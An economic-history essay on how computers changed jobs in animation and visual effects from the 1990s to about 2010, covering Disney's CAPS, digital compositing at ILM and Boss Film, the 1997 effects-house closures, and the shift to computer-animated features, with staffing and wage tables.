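By September 1994 at least four companies were preparing to compete with Disney. Fox had announced a $100 million studio in Arizona with 300 employees. Steven Spielberg's company Amblin was moving its London studio to Burbank and planned a staff of about 300 there. Only about 50 of them had agreed to come from London. Warner Bros. was setting up a feature unit, and Turner Pictures hoped to release a film every 12 to 18 months.

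Disney had many of the best-known animators under contract, so its rivals recruited from art schools. One 22-year-old graduate of the California Institute of the Arts started at Turner on $950 a week, or $49,400 a year. That was over $1,000 a year more than the average new graduate of the University of Southern California's business school earned. A classmate had five job offers. Established animators could earn $75,000 to $100,000 a year on a project lasting three or four years.

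Competition for animators intensified when Jeffrey Katzenberg, who had run Disney's film studios, left in 1994 and founded DreamWorks with Spielberg and the music executive David Geffen. DreamWorks hired Disney's head of story on *Pocahontas* and tried to hire Andreas Deja, who had animated the villain of *The Lion King*. Disney offered new animators signing bonuses of up to $25,000, The Independent reported, and directors of animated films were earning $15,000 a week. A senior animator willing to move to California could get $2,200 a week and a housing allowance.

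Beginners gained less from the later bidding. In April 1997, *Hollywood Animated Over Artist Shortage* (Dawes) put starting pay at $800 to $1,200 a week, a range that includes the Turner graduate's salary three years earlier. By then studios were also hiring from abroad. An adviser to California's governor said that about 60 per cent of the artists hired were from other countries. She had a reason to stress the number, because she was arguing for state grants to train Californians, but studios were employing full-time immigration lawyers to get visas.

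They also opened studios where the artists lived. In August 1997 Disney had about 300 people in Paris and Warner Bros. had more than 100 in London, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drawing on Talent Overseas*. With a London studio, Warner could hire people who would not move to Los Angeles.

### How much of the boom was due to CAPS?

The timing suggests that CAPS was not the main cause of the boom. *The Little Mermaid* was a hit in 1989, and Disney had used CAPS for only one scene, near the end. Spielberg had already produced two successful hand-drawn features without it, *An American Tail* (1986) and *The Land Before Time* (1988). *The Rescuers Down Under* made full use of CAPS, including in its spectacular flying scenes, but sold poorly.

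Hanna-Barbera had used computers earlier, but they brought no similar boom to television, where networks paid little for each episode. A successful feature could earn far more than it cost, so Disney had good reason to spend the savings from digital painting on a better-looking film.

If a film cost as much as before, the elasticity rule cannot explain the boom, because there was no price cut to make studios order more films. But a film could now earn more. The Los Angeles Times named Disney's success with *Aladdin* and *The Lion King* as the main reason rival studios invested, and noted that a hit also sold home videos, CDs and merchandise. It did not separate video income from the rest, so the share of the hiring that home video paid for is unknown. Dawes also listed television series, video games and commercials as sources of demand for artists.

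Disney's total workforce rose from 29,000 in 1984 to 117,000 about fourteen years later, according to *Work in Progress* (Eisner and Schwartz, 1998). Part of that increase came from buying other companies, including the ABC television network. Animation grew about three times as fast as the company as a whole, so general expansion doesn't explain animation's growth. But Disney's fast-growing revenue meant it could afford to hire artists well before their films came out.

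CAPS may still have helped produce the hits. Schneider said Disney could not have made its films as quickly or as well by the old methods. He was not neutral, having pushed for the system, but releasing a film nearly every year would have been difficult with hand-painted cels and hundreds of multiplane shots. Nobody can say how many tickets the richer images sold, because there is no version of *The Lion King* without them to compare.

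Computers had also left the animators' own work largely unchanged. In a 1997 interview quoted by Cartoon Research, Don Bluth, who ran Fox's Arizona studio, said computers had "taken the burden of labor off our shoulders" but animation was "still very much a hand process". A studio that wanted another hand-drawn hit still had to hire people to draw it. The rush to hire them was already easing that spring, and one talent agent told Dawes that studios now cared more about talent than about "bodies".

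## Digital compositing replaces the optical printer, 1982 to 2000

By 1990 Disney had stopped photographing painted cels for its features. Effects houses did similar work, combining film of models, actors and painted scenery, and kept using optical printers for a few more years. Paul Taglianetti, who moved to Los Angeles in 1991 to work in films, told Kirill (2024), in *The Screens of Demolition Man*, that most effects houses in California still used them. Yet ILM's parent company, Lucasfilm, had been putting computer-generated images into films since 1982, and two of its researchers had published the arithmetic for combining such images in 1984.

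### A blue-screen shot on film

Vargo, in *Blue Screen Process*, explains how ILM's optical department made its simplest composites in about 1980. For a shot of one spaceship over one background, a camera crew filmed the ship in front of a glowing blue screen. The department then made these strips of film:

1. A blue print, which is a black-and-white copy of the negative made with blue light. The blue screen comes out completely clear on it.
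2. Two separations, which are black-and-white copies made with red light and with green light. They record the ship's colours. (A blue separation would leave blue fringes, so the green one did both jobs.)
3. Two cover mattes, one for each separation. The operator made them by running the negative and the blue print through the printer together. A cover matte blocks light everywhere except where the ship is.
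4. An intermatte, which is a cover matte with much higher contrast, and from that a hold-out, which shows the ship as a black silhouette on clear film.
5. A positive copy of the background.

That made eight new strips before any images were combined. The operator then threaded unexposed film into the printer's camera and exposed it four times, rewinding it between passes. The first pass printed the red separation with red light, the second printed the green separation with green light, and the third printed the green separation again with blue light. Each separation ran together with its cover matte. The last pass printed the background, while the hold-out kept light off the area where the ship already was so that the background would not show through it.

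Copying film raises its contrast and loses fine detail. ILM reduced these effects by filming its models on oversized frames, which the optical printer then shrank to normal size. According to *American Cinematographer*, ILM also made low-contrast prints for the laser beams in *Star Wars* to offset the contrast the printer would add.

Several trades handled the film before it reached the printer. After rotoscope artists drew the masks, line-up staff laid the strips side by side, matched their punched marks, and spliced them onto reels with strips for other shots that needed similar printing. A negative cutter then cut the original film to match.

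A complicated shot could keep an optical printer running around the clock. In 1986 or 1987, two ILM operators, Jon Alexander and Don Clark, combined about 60 elements for a shot of icy comets in a Disneyland ride. Alexander said in *ILM Celebrates the Career of Compositing Supervisor Jon Alexander* (Seastrom 2024) that they split the job into 12-hour shifts because they could not switch the printer off. If its motors cooled, later passes might not line up with earlier ones.

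Richard Edlund, who supervised effects at ILM before founding his own company, described a worse case to Rose (1998), in *Poof! They're Gone!*. He remembered combining 75 images for an eight-second shot in *Return of the Jedi*, and estimated that about a dozen people worked on it for the equivalent of a year. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is 24,000 hours for 192 frames, or 125 hours a frame. The figure presumably includes filming the ships as well as printing them. Two of the ships still pass through each other in the finished shot. Seastrom puts the film's most complex space battle shot at little more than 30 elements, so Seastrom and Edlund may be counting different things.

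### The same shot on a computer

Smith (1995), in *Alpha and the History of Digital Compositing*, divides the digital process into four jobs: scanning the film, making a matte, combining the images and recording the result on film. Smith had worked on all four at Lucasfilm.

A scanner turns each frame into a grid of pixels, each with separate numbers for red, green and blue. A program then makes the matte by working out how much of each pixel the ship covers. This number, called alpha, runs from 0 to 1, like the opacity in Hanna-Barbera's cartoon system. Edges, smoke, glass and blurred objects have values in between.

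A computer can't make a perfect matte from a blue-screen shot on its own, because, as Smith had proved, the problem has too many unknowns. The scan supplies three numbers for each pixel, but the program has to find four, which are the foreground object's red, green and blue values and its opacity, called alpha. So a person has to judge whether a bluish pixel is a blue object or a grey one with the screen showing through.

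Porter and Duff (1984), in *Compositing Digital Images*, set out the rules for the next step. They called the operation of placing one image in front of another "over", and it blends colours as Hanna-Barbera's program did:

result = foreground × alpha + background × (1 − alpha)

Suppose the edge of a pale wing covers 60 per cent of a pixel, with dark blue sky behind it. On a scale of 0 to 255, the wing's red, green and blue values are 200, 180 and 160, and the sky's are 20, 40 and 100. The new pixel is:

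- red: 200 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 128
- green: 180 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 124
- blue: 160 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 = 136

Porter and Duff improved on the earlier system by storing the foreground colours already multiplied by alpha, here as 120, 108 and 96. This saves three multiplications per pixel, which mattered on the slow computers of the time. It also makes it easy to combine several ships into one image with its own alpha and then try that image over different backgrounds. On an optical printer, the ships and the background shared one piece of negative, so changing the background meant printing the ships again.

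The finished frames then go to a film recorder, as they did at Disney. An artist can combine 60 elements this way without degrading any of them, and can correct one without redoing the rest. Alexander said that to fix a mistake on a computer, "you press 'Undo.'" He remembered finishing hours of work at the printer, turning on the darkroom lights and realising he had left the film can open.

A computer-generated ship doesn't need a blue screen, because the program calculates alpha while it draws the ship. Digital compositing therefore made CGI easier to use, and CGI could replace the model and the camera crew as well as the optical printer.

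High costs delayed digital compositing for about a decade. In 1975 Smith's laboratory paid $260,000 for enough memory to hold one video image with its alpha, and a film frame has far more pixels. Edlund's company, Boss Film Studios, did some early work on a Cray supercomputer, which he said cost $35,000 "every time we touched a button" (Huffstutter 1997, *Fade to Black*). Ross (2011), who joined ILM's management in the late 1980s, found a freeze on capital spending and very few personal computers there in 1989, after Lucasfilm had sold Pixar.

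Neither Rose nor Seastrom says how many hours the comet or battle shot would have taken digitally, so the labour saved per shot is unknown.

### *Jurassic Park* and the stop-motion team

In stop-motion, an animator moves a puppet slightly, photographs one frame and moves it again. Each frame is sharp, so fast movement looks jerky. Phil Tippett, who ran an effects company in Berkeley, had pioneered a version called go-motion, in which motors move the puppet while the camera's shutter is open, blurring the image.

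Steven Spielberg planned to use go-motion for the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* whenever the whole animal had to move, and mechanical dinosaurs built by Stan Winston's workshop for other shots. ILM was writing software to add more blur to the go-motion puppets. According to Westword's *Building the Perfect Beast*, Spielberg planned to use computer animation for only a couple of herd shots.

Meanwhile, two ILM artists, Steve Williams and Mark Dippé, were secretly making a computer-generated *Tyrannosaurus*. When Spielberg saw the test, he dropped go-motion. Tippett told him, "I feel extinct," and Spielberg gave a version of the line to a character in the film. Tippett's staff heard the news in April 1992, the animator Randal Dutra recalled in befores & afters' *The oral history of the Dinosaur Input Device* (2020). Dutra had already spent five months on preparations.

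The finished *Jurassic Park* has six minutes of computer-generated dinosaurs and nine of mechanical ones, according to ILM's *Breathing Life into the Dinosaurs of Jurassic Park* (2015). Robertson (1997) counts 52 computer-generated shots in *Real Troopers*, an average of about seven seconds each. CGI had replaced the planned puppets, but Winston's workshop still supplied most of the dinosaurs' screen time.

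Tippett's animators kept their jobs because ILM didn't have enough people who could animate a living creature. Most computer animators had made flying logos and cartoons for commercials. Tippett's team had studied animals for years, but some had barely used a mouse, and there was no time to teach them. Craig Hayes, the designer at Tippett's company, remembered animators watching their hands on the mouse instead of the cursor on the screen.

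So the two companies, with help from Pixar, built a puppet that controlled a computer model. It was a metal skeleton with a sensor at each joint. An animator posed it by hand, as in stop-motion, and the computer recorded the angles. The largest version had 74 sensors and 296 wires, and electrical noise from the motors sometimes made a dinosaur's legs shoot sideways on screen. Tippett's team used the puppets for 15 of the 52 shots, including the *Tyrannosaurus* attack on the cars. ILM's animators often had to correct the results, for instance by fixing a foot that had drifted off a car.

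Tippett Studio had 15 people on *Jurassic Park* and about 30 on its next computer-animated job. By Robertson's account, it eventually tripled in size for *Starship Troopers* (1997), which had 218 creature shots. None of its modellers or painters had used computer graphics before joining the studio. Hayes preferred to hire people who had made real sculptures and moulds. Dutra became an animation director on the *Jurassic Park* sequel.

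Most of the new animation jobs went to people with different training, though. On *Starship Troopers*, 15 animators worked with ordinary software and four used the puppets. Trey Stokes, who ran the department, had wanted more stop-motion animators, but all those in the San Francisco area were booked on the director Henry Selick's films. Stop-motion features therefore gave these animators other work for at least a few years. Stokes never filled one of the four puppet stations, and as far as he remembers, the studio did not use the device on its next films.

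The jobs lost because of the test are also hard to count, since some would have been new positions and never appeared in any headcount. Jules Roman, the studio's co-owner, told Robertson that before the change the studio had been discussing how it would expand for the film.

### Printer operators, model makers, matte painters and rotoscope artists

ILM stopped using optical printers in about 1993. *The History of the Optical Printer* (Edwards, 2021) dates the retirement of ILM's oldest machine, which still worked, to that year. Rose also gives 1993 but names *Death Becomes Her* (1992) as the last film, so the last job may have been slightly earlier. Boss began buying digital equipment in earnest in 1993, and its old optical machines were still sitting unused in spare offices four years later.

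Neither Edwards nor Rose says how many operators and line-up staff lost their jobs at ILM. Alexander was one who stayed. He had studied engineering as well as cinematography, and ILM first hired him for three months in 1986. He moved to digital compositing in the early 1990s, was supervising other compositors by 1998, and retired after 38 years at the company. Line-up staff probably had a harder time, because a computer can match frames by number.

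Some camera operators also changed trades. John Knoll joined ILM as a camera assistant in 1986 and moved to computer graphics three years later for *The Abyss*, according to Creative Bloq's *ILM veterans look back on 40 years of VFX magic*. These examples come from retirement and anniversary articles, which tend to feature people who stayed in the business, so they show that retraining was possible but not how common it was.

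Model makers kept their jobs longer than printer operators. Digital compositing could add a filmed model to a shot just as well as a computer-generated one, and for several years a real model often looked better. For the reissue of *Star Wars*, one ILM artist built a city entirely in the computer, while Paul Huston, who had built models for the original film, made part of the same city from foam board, paint cans and plastic balls. He then photographed it and scanned the pictures, *American Cinematographer* reported. In 1998, when ILM's model shop was building for the new *Star Wars* films, so many computer artists came to watch that ILM had to limit visits, according to Barkan, writing for the computer graphics association SIGGRAPH.

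The shop declined in the following decade. John Goodson, who had joined it in 1988, became a digital artist in about 2005. Animation Magazine's *ILM Selling Physical Unit* reported that after Lucasfilm moved to a new headquarters in San Francisco, ILM left its models and stage unit behind and negotiated the unit's sale to Mark Anderson, a veteran model maker. The sale would have moved jobs out of ILM without necessarily ending them.

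ILM's matte department was so small that the loss of every job in it would barely have changed industry employment. Two of its former members, Craig Barron and Michael Pangrazio, founded Matte World with a producer in 1988. When the business went digital, the company changed its methods and added "Digital" to its name. It closed in August 2012 and blamed the cost of technology, studios' cost-cutting and foreign competition, according to *Matte World Digital Closes* (Moltenbrey, 2012). Digital matte painters also took on new tasks, such as projecting a painting onto three-dimensional shapes so that the camera could move through it.

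Rotoscope artists kept much of their old task when they moved to computers. They still had to outline objects frame by frame when a blue screen had failed or had not been used. Robertson lists them among the usual staff of a computer effects studio in 1997. Computers also made it much easier to erase things. Time's *They Put The ILM In Film* noted that artists had once removed the wires holding up "flying" actors frame by frame, and that ILM could now remove them digitally and restore the background. That should have reduced the work on each shot, but it also encouraged directors to leave wires and other unwanted objects in view. By 1998 small companies were making a business of removing them.

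The best staffing figures for a whole company come from Boss. In its optical years it employed about 300 people in its model shops, paint rooms, machine shops and filming stages. By 1997 it had about 90, a fall of 70 per cent. Annual revenue fell by 20 per cent, from about $25 million to $20 million. Revenue per employee therefore rose from about $83,000 to $222,000, ignoring inflation.

Digital methods probably explain much of that, since Boss no longer needed model makers and machinists for many of its shots. But part of the work had gone to other companies. On *Air Force One*, Boss subcontracted 265 of about 300 scenes to Cinesite, an effects house owned by Kodak. The work of Cinesite's artists counted toward Boss's revenue, but the artists weren't included in its headcount.

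### The closures of 1997 and 1998

Three of the best-known effects employers in Los Angeles closed or made large cuts in 1997, even though films were using more effects than ever and computer artists were scarce. In 1996, studios had been offering people with limited experience $50,000 to $75,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Digital Job Is His Ticket From ‘Paradise’*.

| Company | Date | Jobs |
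| --- | --- | --- |
| Warner Digital | closure announced June 1997 | about 150 |
| Digital Domain | July 1997 | 34, a tenth of its staff |
| Boss Film | closed August 1997 | about 90 |
| Digital Domain | total reported by March 1998 | more than 100, about a third of its permanent staff |

The first three figures are from the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shakeout*, and the last is from Rose. If Rose's figure includes the 34 people Digital Domain laid off in July, the table adds up to at least 340 jobs. Digital Domain also let many contract workers go. The Los Angeles Times' *Special Effects Firm Boss Film Closes Its Doors* reported that the animators' union counted at least 7,000 animators in the Los Angeles area at the time, earning an average of $104,000 a year. The job losses in the table equal about 5 per cent of that number, but the two groups only partly overlap. Only nine of the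 34 people laid off in July were digital artists.

Box-office failures were part of the cause. Scott Ross, by then president of Digital Domain, said "the faucet closed" after several films with expensive effects did badly and studios approved fewer scripts like them. Rose names *Speed 2*, *Volcano* and *Starship Troopers*. But *Starship Troopers* opened in November, three months after Boss closed, and Warner announced its decision in June, before the summer season ended. Failed films can explain Digital Domain's later layoffs much better than they explain the two closures.

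Edlund put more weight on the cost of going digital. An appraiser had valued Boss's optical equipment at $7 million to $9 million in the mid-1980s. By the early 1990s Edlund doubted he could get ten cents on the dollar for it, and he spent $4 million on computers in 1993. Boss survived the initial purchase because a Super Bowl commercial paid for about 30 workstations, but the running costs were harder to bear. Maintaining the machines and paying a minimum staff of 90 cost $1 million a month, or 60 per cent of the company's revenue.

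ILM's costs had changed in the same way. Jim Morris, who ran its parent company, Lucas Digital, told Rose that wages had been eight times equipment costs a decade earlier and that the two were now about equal. An effects house could once lay people off between films, but it had to keep paying for computers. Morris compared the business to a 747 that needs every seat full to make money.

This also weakens the rule linking elasticity to employment, which assumes that labour is the whole cost. If wages are half the cost of a shot and equipment costs stay the same, halving the hours cuts the total cost by only a quarter. The elasticity of demand would then have to be about 2.4, not 1, to keep everybody employed.

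Cheap desktop computers are a less convincing explanation for Boss's failure in particular. Edlund complained that it had become too easy to enter the business, and other executives agreed that personal computers were bringing in new competitors. But the only contract Edlund described losing, by $1 million, went to "another big local effects house". Small companies mostly took retouching jobs, though they may have kept prices down.

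The number of large rivals also mattered. Ross said studios had opened their own effects departments because they feared depending on one or two suppliers. Once there were plenty of suppliers, a studio could make them compete for its work and no longer needed its own department. This explanation fits Warner, which could have afforded to keep its computers.

Profit margins had always been thin. Morris put them at 5 per cent of revenue in a good year and 10 per cent in a great one. Thin margins therefore can't explain why the closures came in 1997, but they do explain why Boss had so little room for error. At 5 per cent, its $20 million in revenue would have produced $1 million of profit, so matching that rival's bid would have cost a year's profit. By 1997 rising salaries and falling bids had pushed margins across the industry below 5 per cent.

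Effects houses had always earned little and gone through gaps between films. Digital equipment made those gaps far more expensive, which is the most likely reason the houses closed. Edlund closed Boss while he could still pay its debts.

The gap in orders was short. *Titanic* opened in December 1997, and its success revived demand for effects. By March, Digital Domain was planning to hire 60 people, all digital artists.

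## Computer animation displaces hand-drawn features, 1995 to 2015

In November 1995, Pixar released *Toy Story*, the first feature film animated entirely by computer. Disney had commissioned it, but Disney's own animators continued to draw by hand. By January 2004, Disney had closed its animation studios in Paris, Tokyo and Florida, and its animation staff had shrunk to just over a quarter of its peak. Computer animation was one cause. Another was that hand-drawn films had become very expensive just as their ticket sales began to fall.

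### How a computer-animated film divides the work

Wired reported that Pixar's modellers first built the characters and sets as three-dimensional shapes in the computer, making about 400 models. They then added controls to each character so that an animator could bend a wrist or open a mouth, a job studios now call rigging. Each character took months. Woody, the toy cowboy, had 723 controls, including 212 for his face.

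A layout department positioned the characters and the virtual camera in each shot. Animators set the controls for the key poses, and software calculated the frames in between. Matching a character's face to the actor's recorded voice took about a week for an eight-second shot. At that rate, Pixar's 27 animators would have needed about five months for the faces alone.

Other artists painted the surfaces, adding scuffs to floorboards and dirt to walls, and then lit each scene much as a film crew lights a set. Finally, computers rendered the frames, calculating the colour of every pixel from the shapes, surfaces and lights. *Toy Story* took 800,000 machine-hours to render 114,240 frames, an average of seven hours each. A difficult frame could take 24 hours, according to SFO Museum's *Toy Story at Twenty*.

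Several hand-drawn jobs don't exist in this process. The software generates the frames between poses, which in-betweeners used to draw, and there are no rough lines to clean up. Rendering does the colouring, which Disney's ink-and-paint staff had done on computers since 1989. Kevin Koch, the president of the Animation Guild, told Animation Magazine that digital ink and paint was "a completely lost job category" for anyone who couldn't move into compositing. The closest job to clean-up was "finaling", which means repairing places where parts of computer models pass through each other. Koch thought it so technical that a clean-up artist would almost be starting from scratch.

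Computer animation also shifts more of the work to the start of production. A hand-drawn film needs new drawings for every second, while a computer-animated film needs months of modelling and rigging before a character can move. After that, changes can be quick. *Toy Story*'s director, John Lasseter, gave Wired the example of slowing an arm movement by 15 per cent. A hand-drawn animator would have to erase and redraw the movement, but a Pixar animator only had to move a key frame.

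### The early saving

Pixar's crew for *Toy Story* reached 110 people, compared with a staff of 800 for *The Lion King* the year before. *Toy Story* took more than four years to make, while *The Hunchback of Notre Dame*, with a team of 600, took three. But Pixar had only 24 people on the film until early 1994, so its total labour was very roughly 250 person-years. Disney's 600 people would have put in 1,800 person-years if they had all stayed for the full three years. Even if they stayed for half that time on average, *Hunchback* needed more than three times as much labour as *Toy Story*.

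According to Tech Monitor, Pixar said at the time that the team of animators was one of the main costs of traditional animation, and that it had cut this cost significantly. But *Toy Story*'s art director, Ralph Eggleston, told Wired that computers made nothing easier, cheaper or faster and that "you just trade one set of problems for another."

The crew count also leaves out the nine years Pixar had spent developing its animation software. The film's subject suited computer animation because most of the characters were toys, and Lasseter's team gave the human characters a simplified look because realistic hair and skin were so difficult. The film was not especially cheap either. It cost $30 million, as much as *The Swan Princess*, an independent hand-drawn feature of 1994.

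Pixar then grew quickly. It hired 125 people in 1996, bringing its staff to more than 300, according to Pixar Wiki, a fan site that cites the company's report to shareholders. By 1999 it had 430, according to the company profile *Pixar Animation Studios*. Some of them worked on other films, so the crew for each film may not have quadrupled. Budgets better show whether the saving lasted. The table adjusts them for inflation using the US consumer price index. The figure for *Tarzan* comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Plans Big Cuts in Feature Animation*, published in April 2001, and those for the two films of 2002 come from the Associated Press' *Disney animation studio in Orlando, Fla., is closing*.

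| Film | Method | Budget | In 2010 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Toy Story* (1995) | computer | $30 million | $43 million |
| *Tarzan* (1999) | hand-drawn | over $150 million | over $196 million |
| *Toy Story 2* (1999) | computer | $90 million | $118 million |
| *Lilo & Stitch* (2002) | hand-drawn | about $80 million | $97 million |
| *Treasure Planet* (2002) | hand-drawn | about $140 million | $170 million |
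| *Toy Story 3* (2010) | computer | $200 million | $200 million |

In 1999 a computer-animated film could cost 40 per cent less than Disney's most expensive hand-drawn one. By 2010 that gap had closed. *Toy Story 3* cost about as much as *Tarzan* and twice as much as *Lilo & Stitch*. Pixar started work on it in 2006, so it also took about as long to make as *Tarzan*. Per minute of film, it cost 3.7 times as much as the original *Toy Story*. Budgets also pay for actors, computers and executives, so they are an imperfect guide to hours of work, but a studio probably could not spend that much more without employing many more people.

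### A feature made by 50 people

Around 2004, Frank Gladstone, DreamWorks' head of artistic development, predicted that crews could become much smaller. He said in Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels* that it was "not at all inconceivable" to make an animated feature with 50 or 60 people.

Ann Daly, who ran feature animation at DreamWorks, told Animation Magazine that the studio had let about 100 people go because a computer-animated film needed about 100 fewer people than one combining drawings and computer images. This is unusually direct evidence that a technology reduced a crew, and it comes from the employer.

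The large studios did not go on to make films with 60 people. ImageMovers Digital, which made *A Christmas Carol* (2009), had 450 employees when Disney announced its closure in March 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney to close Bob Zemeckis' digital film studio, laying off hundreds*. It had that many even though it used motion capture, which records actors' movements and might have been expected to save animators some work. DreamWorks laid off more than 300 people in early 2013 and began another round of layoffs in January 2015. Fortune's *DreamWorks Animation begins layoffs, number unknown* (2015) cited reports that up to 400 jobs could be cut.

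Budgets support the same conclusion. If each person cost $150,000 a year, a crew of 60 would cost $36 million over four years, less than a fifth of the budget of *Toy Story 3*. Gladstone was talking about what was possible, and he may well have been right, but the big studios chose to spend far more.

### Disney's animation staff, 1999 to 2004

Disney's animation president, Thomas Schumacher, said the unit peaked at 2,200 employees in 1999, according to The Advocate's *Walt Disney lays off 250 animation employees* (2002). Another news report, *Disney Shuts Florida Animation Studio Unit*, dates the same peak to late 1997. Later counts vary between newspapers, partly because some include contractors.

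| Date | Animation staff |
| --- | --- |
| 1999 | 2,200 |
| April 2001 | about 2,000 |
| after the cuts of 2001 | 1,368 |
| March 2002 | 1,300 to 1,500 |
| late 2003 | about 900 |
| January 2004 | 600 |

The 1,368 figure comes from Orlando Weekly's *Animated hijinks*, which gives 1,846 as the number before the June 2001 cut. For March 2002, the New York Times reported 1,500 employees and contractors, according to Macdonald in *Disney Cuts Jobs*. The Wall Street Journal reported 1,350, according to *Disney to Cut Another 250 Jobs at Animation Unit, WSJ Reports*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts* gave 1,300. The last drop, from 900 to 600, came mostly from the closure of the Florida studio, which eliminated about 258 jobs.

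Pay fell as well. In April 2001 Schumacher told department heads that everybody would have to take a pay cut of 30 to 50 per cent when their contracts expired, the Los Angeles Times reported. Tom Sito, the president of the guild local, said that a journeyman animator's pay had risen from $1,500 a week to nearly $3,000 during the hiring boom of the 1990s. A 50 per cent cut would undo that rise.

### Which departments went first

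Disney made its first layoffs because it intended to make fewer hand-drawn films, not because computers had replaced the artists. It said it would make only one hand-drawn film at a time once it finished *Treasure Planet*. In 2001 the Burbank studio planned to cut 33 of its 71 animators and 23 of its 41 layout artists, or about half of each group, but just over 30 of its 127 clean-up artists, about a quarter. If computers had caused the layoffs, Disney should have started with clean-up, which has no real counterpart in computer animation, rather than animation and layout, which do.

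Disney was laying off computer artists too. At the end of 2001 it closed its visual effects division, the Secret Lab, cutting 300 jobs, according to Animation World Network's *Disney Feature Animation Cuts More Than 250 Jobs* (2002). The same report puts the earlier Burbank layoffs at about 200. The two figures together match the 500 jobs that the Los Angeles Times said Disney animation lost that year. If both sources counted the same jobs, three-fifths of those lost were in visual effects.

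In the next round of cuts, announced in March 2002, Disney said it would shrink its clean-up department from more than 90 positions to six by May 2003. Six clean-up artists were too few for another full-length hand-drawn film in Burbank. Schumacher said that films due in 2006 and 2007 would need different skills from those of the current staff.

### Costs, ticket sales and beliefs about audiences

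Disney executives justified the 2001 cuts by telling animators that the studio could no longer make a profit on a film that grossed $100 million. *The Emperor's New Groove* (2000) grossed $89 million in the United States and *Atlantis* (2001) $84 million, compared with $312 million for *The Lion King*. *The Emperor's New Groove* had cost $80 million, according to Orlando Weekly's *Time for a toon up*, and cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales. The studio's most profitable recent animated film was *The Tigger Movie*, which cost $6.5 million and brought in more than $150 million from tickets and videos.

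High wages, the result of earlier competition for people who could draw, were a major cause of rising costs. The Wall Street Journal also blamed Disney's investment in computer animation. The new technology may therefore have put pressure on hand-drawn jobs before it replaced any of them.

By the spring of 2002 Disney's executives could also see that computer-animated films were drawing large audiences. *Shrek* and *Monsters, Inc.* had been huge hits in 2001, and *Ice Age* had just taken $48 million in its first weekend. When Disney closed the Florida studio, Deseret News' *Disney closes Orlando animation studio* reported that hand-drawn films "cost far more" than computer-animated ones. That was true of *Tarzan* and *Treasure Planet*, but the Florida studio had recently made most of *Lilo & Stitch*, a profitable hand-drawn film that cost less than *Toy Story 2* even before adjusting for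 inflation and took nearly $146 million in cinemas.

In Animation Magazine's *Disney's Latest 2D Casualty*, Koch said executives decided to stop the Florida studio's next film before *Brother Bear* came out because they expected *Brother Bear* to fail as *Treasure Planet* had. David Stainton, who had succeeded Schumacher, said the cancelled film's story didn't have broad enough appeal. Half of the film was computer-generated, so a dislike of hand-drawn animation can't have been the whole reason for cancelling it. Roy E. Disney, who had run the animation department and had just quit the board, blamed the studio's closure on chief executive Michael Eisner's "de-emphasis of creativity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Shuts Animation Studio in Florida*.

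It is also unclear whether audiences were choosing computer animation or better films. Most of the hits came from Pixar and DreamWorks, which had their own writers and directors. *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001) had widely praised computer animation but grossed only about $32 million.

Sending work abroad explains less of the loss in features. Disney had *Jungle Book 2* animated in Australia, but most of the American work that moved overseas was for television, and much of that moved in the 1980s.

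High costs and weak ticket sales are enough to explain the cuts of 2001, but not why Disney then dismantled its clean-up department or why the jobs didn't come back when wages fell. Computer animation does much to explain both, mainly because executives believed audiences preferred it. The smaller crews at DreamWorks show that it also saved labour, though a loss of 100 jobs per film is small compared with the 1,600 that Disney cut.

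By 2006, little hand-drawn feature work was left. In the Los Angeles Times article *Keeping 2-D cartoons alive in a 3-D world*, Steve Hulett, the guild's business representative, estimated that the major studios making such films had employed 2,000 to 3,000 people in the mid-1990s and that only a few hundred remained. The higher figure is about equal to the guild's entire membership at its 1990s peak, including television. Hulett may have been counting studios in Florida and Arizona, or giving a round number.

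### What happened to animators' pay

The Animation Guild surveyed its members' wages in most years from 1996. Its *A Decade of Animator Wages* (2009) gives the median wage for a 40-hour week. The table shows the original figures, with 2008 dollars in brackets, again using the consumer price index.

| Year | Hand-drawn animators | Computer animators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | $1,750 ($2,400) | no separate figure |
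| 1997 | $2,057 ($2,760) | $1,850 ($2,480) |
| 1998 | $2,000 ($2,640) | $1,850 ($2,440) |
| 1999 | $2,050 ($2,650) | $1,800 ($2,330) |
| 2000 | $2,120 ($2,650) | $1,938 ($2,420) |
| 2001 | $2,200 ($2,670) | $1,882 ($2,290) |
| 2003 | $1,963 ($2,300) | $2,000 ($2,340) |
| 2005 | $1,785 ($1,970) | $2,011 ($2,220) |
| 2006 | $1,425 ($1,520) | $1,809 ($1,930) |
| 2007 | $1,530 ($1,590) | $1,672 ($1,740) |
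| 2008 | $2,080 ($2,080) | $1,745 ($1,745) |

Hand-drawn animators' real pay fell by 45 per cent between 1997 and 2006. Computer animators also earned 30 per cent less in real terms in 2008 than in 1997, even though their skills were in demand. The end of the 1990s bidding war accounts for some of the fall in computer animators' pay. Another possible reason is that hundreds of hand-drawn artists were learning the same software and looking for the same jobs.

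In 2008 pay for hand-drawn animators rose by 31 per cent in real terms. The guild attributed the rise to studios hiring traditional animators again, and Disney was making the hand-drawn *The Princess and the Frog* at the time. So hand-drawn animators could still earn a good wage when a studio wanted their skills.

These numbers are uncertain. Only 18 to 23 per cent of members returned the forms. In the early years, "character animators" mostly meant people who drew, but the guild had to guess where some returns were unclear. By 2006 so few people were drawing features that the hand-drawn median may rest on a couple of dozen answers. The median wage also excludes anyone without a wage, a serious omission in a period of mass layoffs.

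### Retraining

Under a federal grant, the guild helped train 800 of its members in Photoshop (painting), Maya (three-dimensional animation) and Shake (compositing). That is nearly half of the 1,700 members it had in about 2000. Hulett told Animation World Network that the classes reached hundreds of traditional artists whom studios eventually laid off. He didn't say how many of the 800 then found work in animation, so the number trained is a poor measure of success.

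Gladstone described how the crafts had fared at DreamWorks. Background painters "moved very well into lighting", because they had always decided where the light fell in a scene and now did it with software instead of paint. Layout artists and character animators could also use much of what they knew. Effects animators, who drew fire and rain, had a harder time because computer effects involved a lot of programming. Some moved into story work instead.

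Clean-up artists had more mixed results than Koch's remarks suggest. Some had never become animators because their drawing was too careful, but they were finding jobs as computer animators. Gladstone said this carefulness no longer held them back once they stopped drawing.

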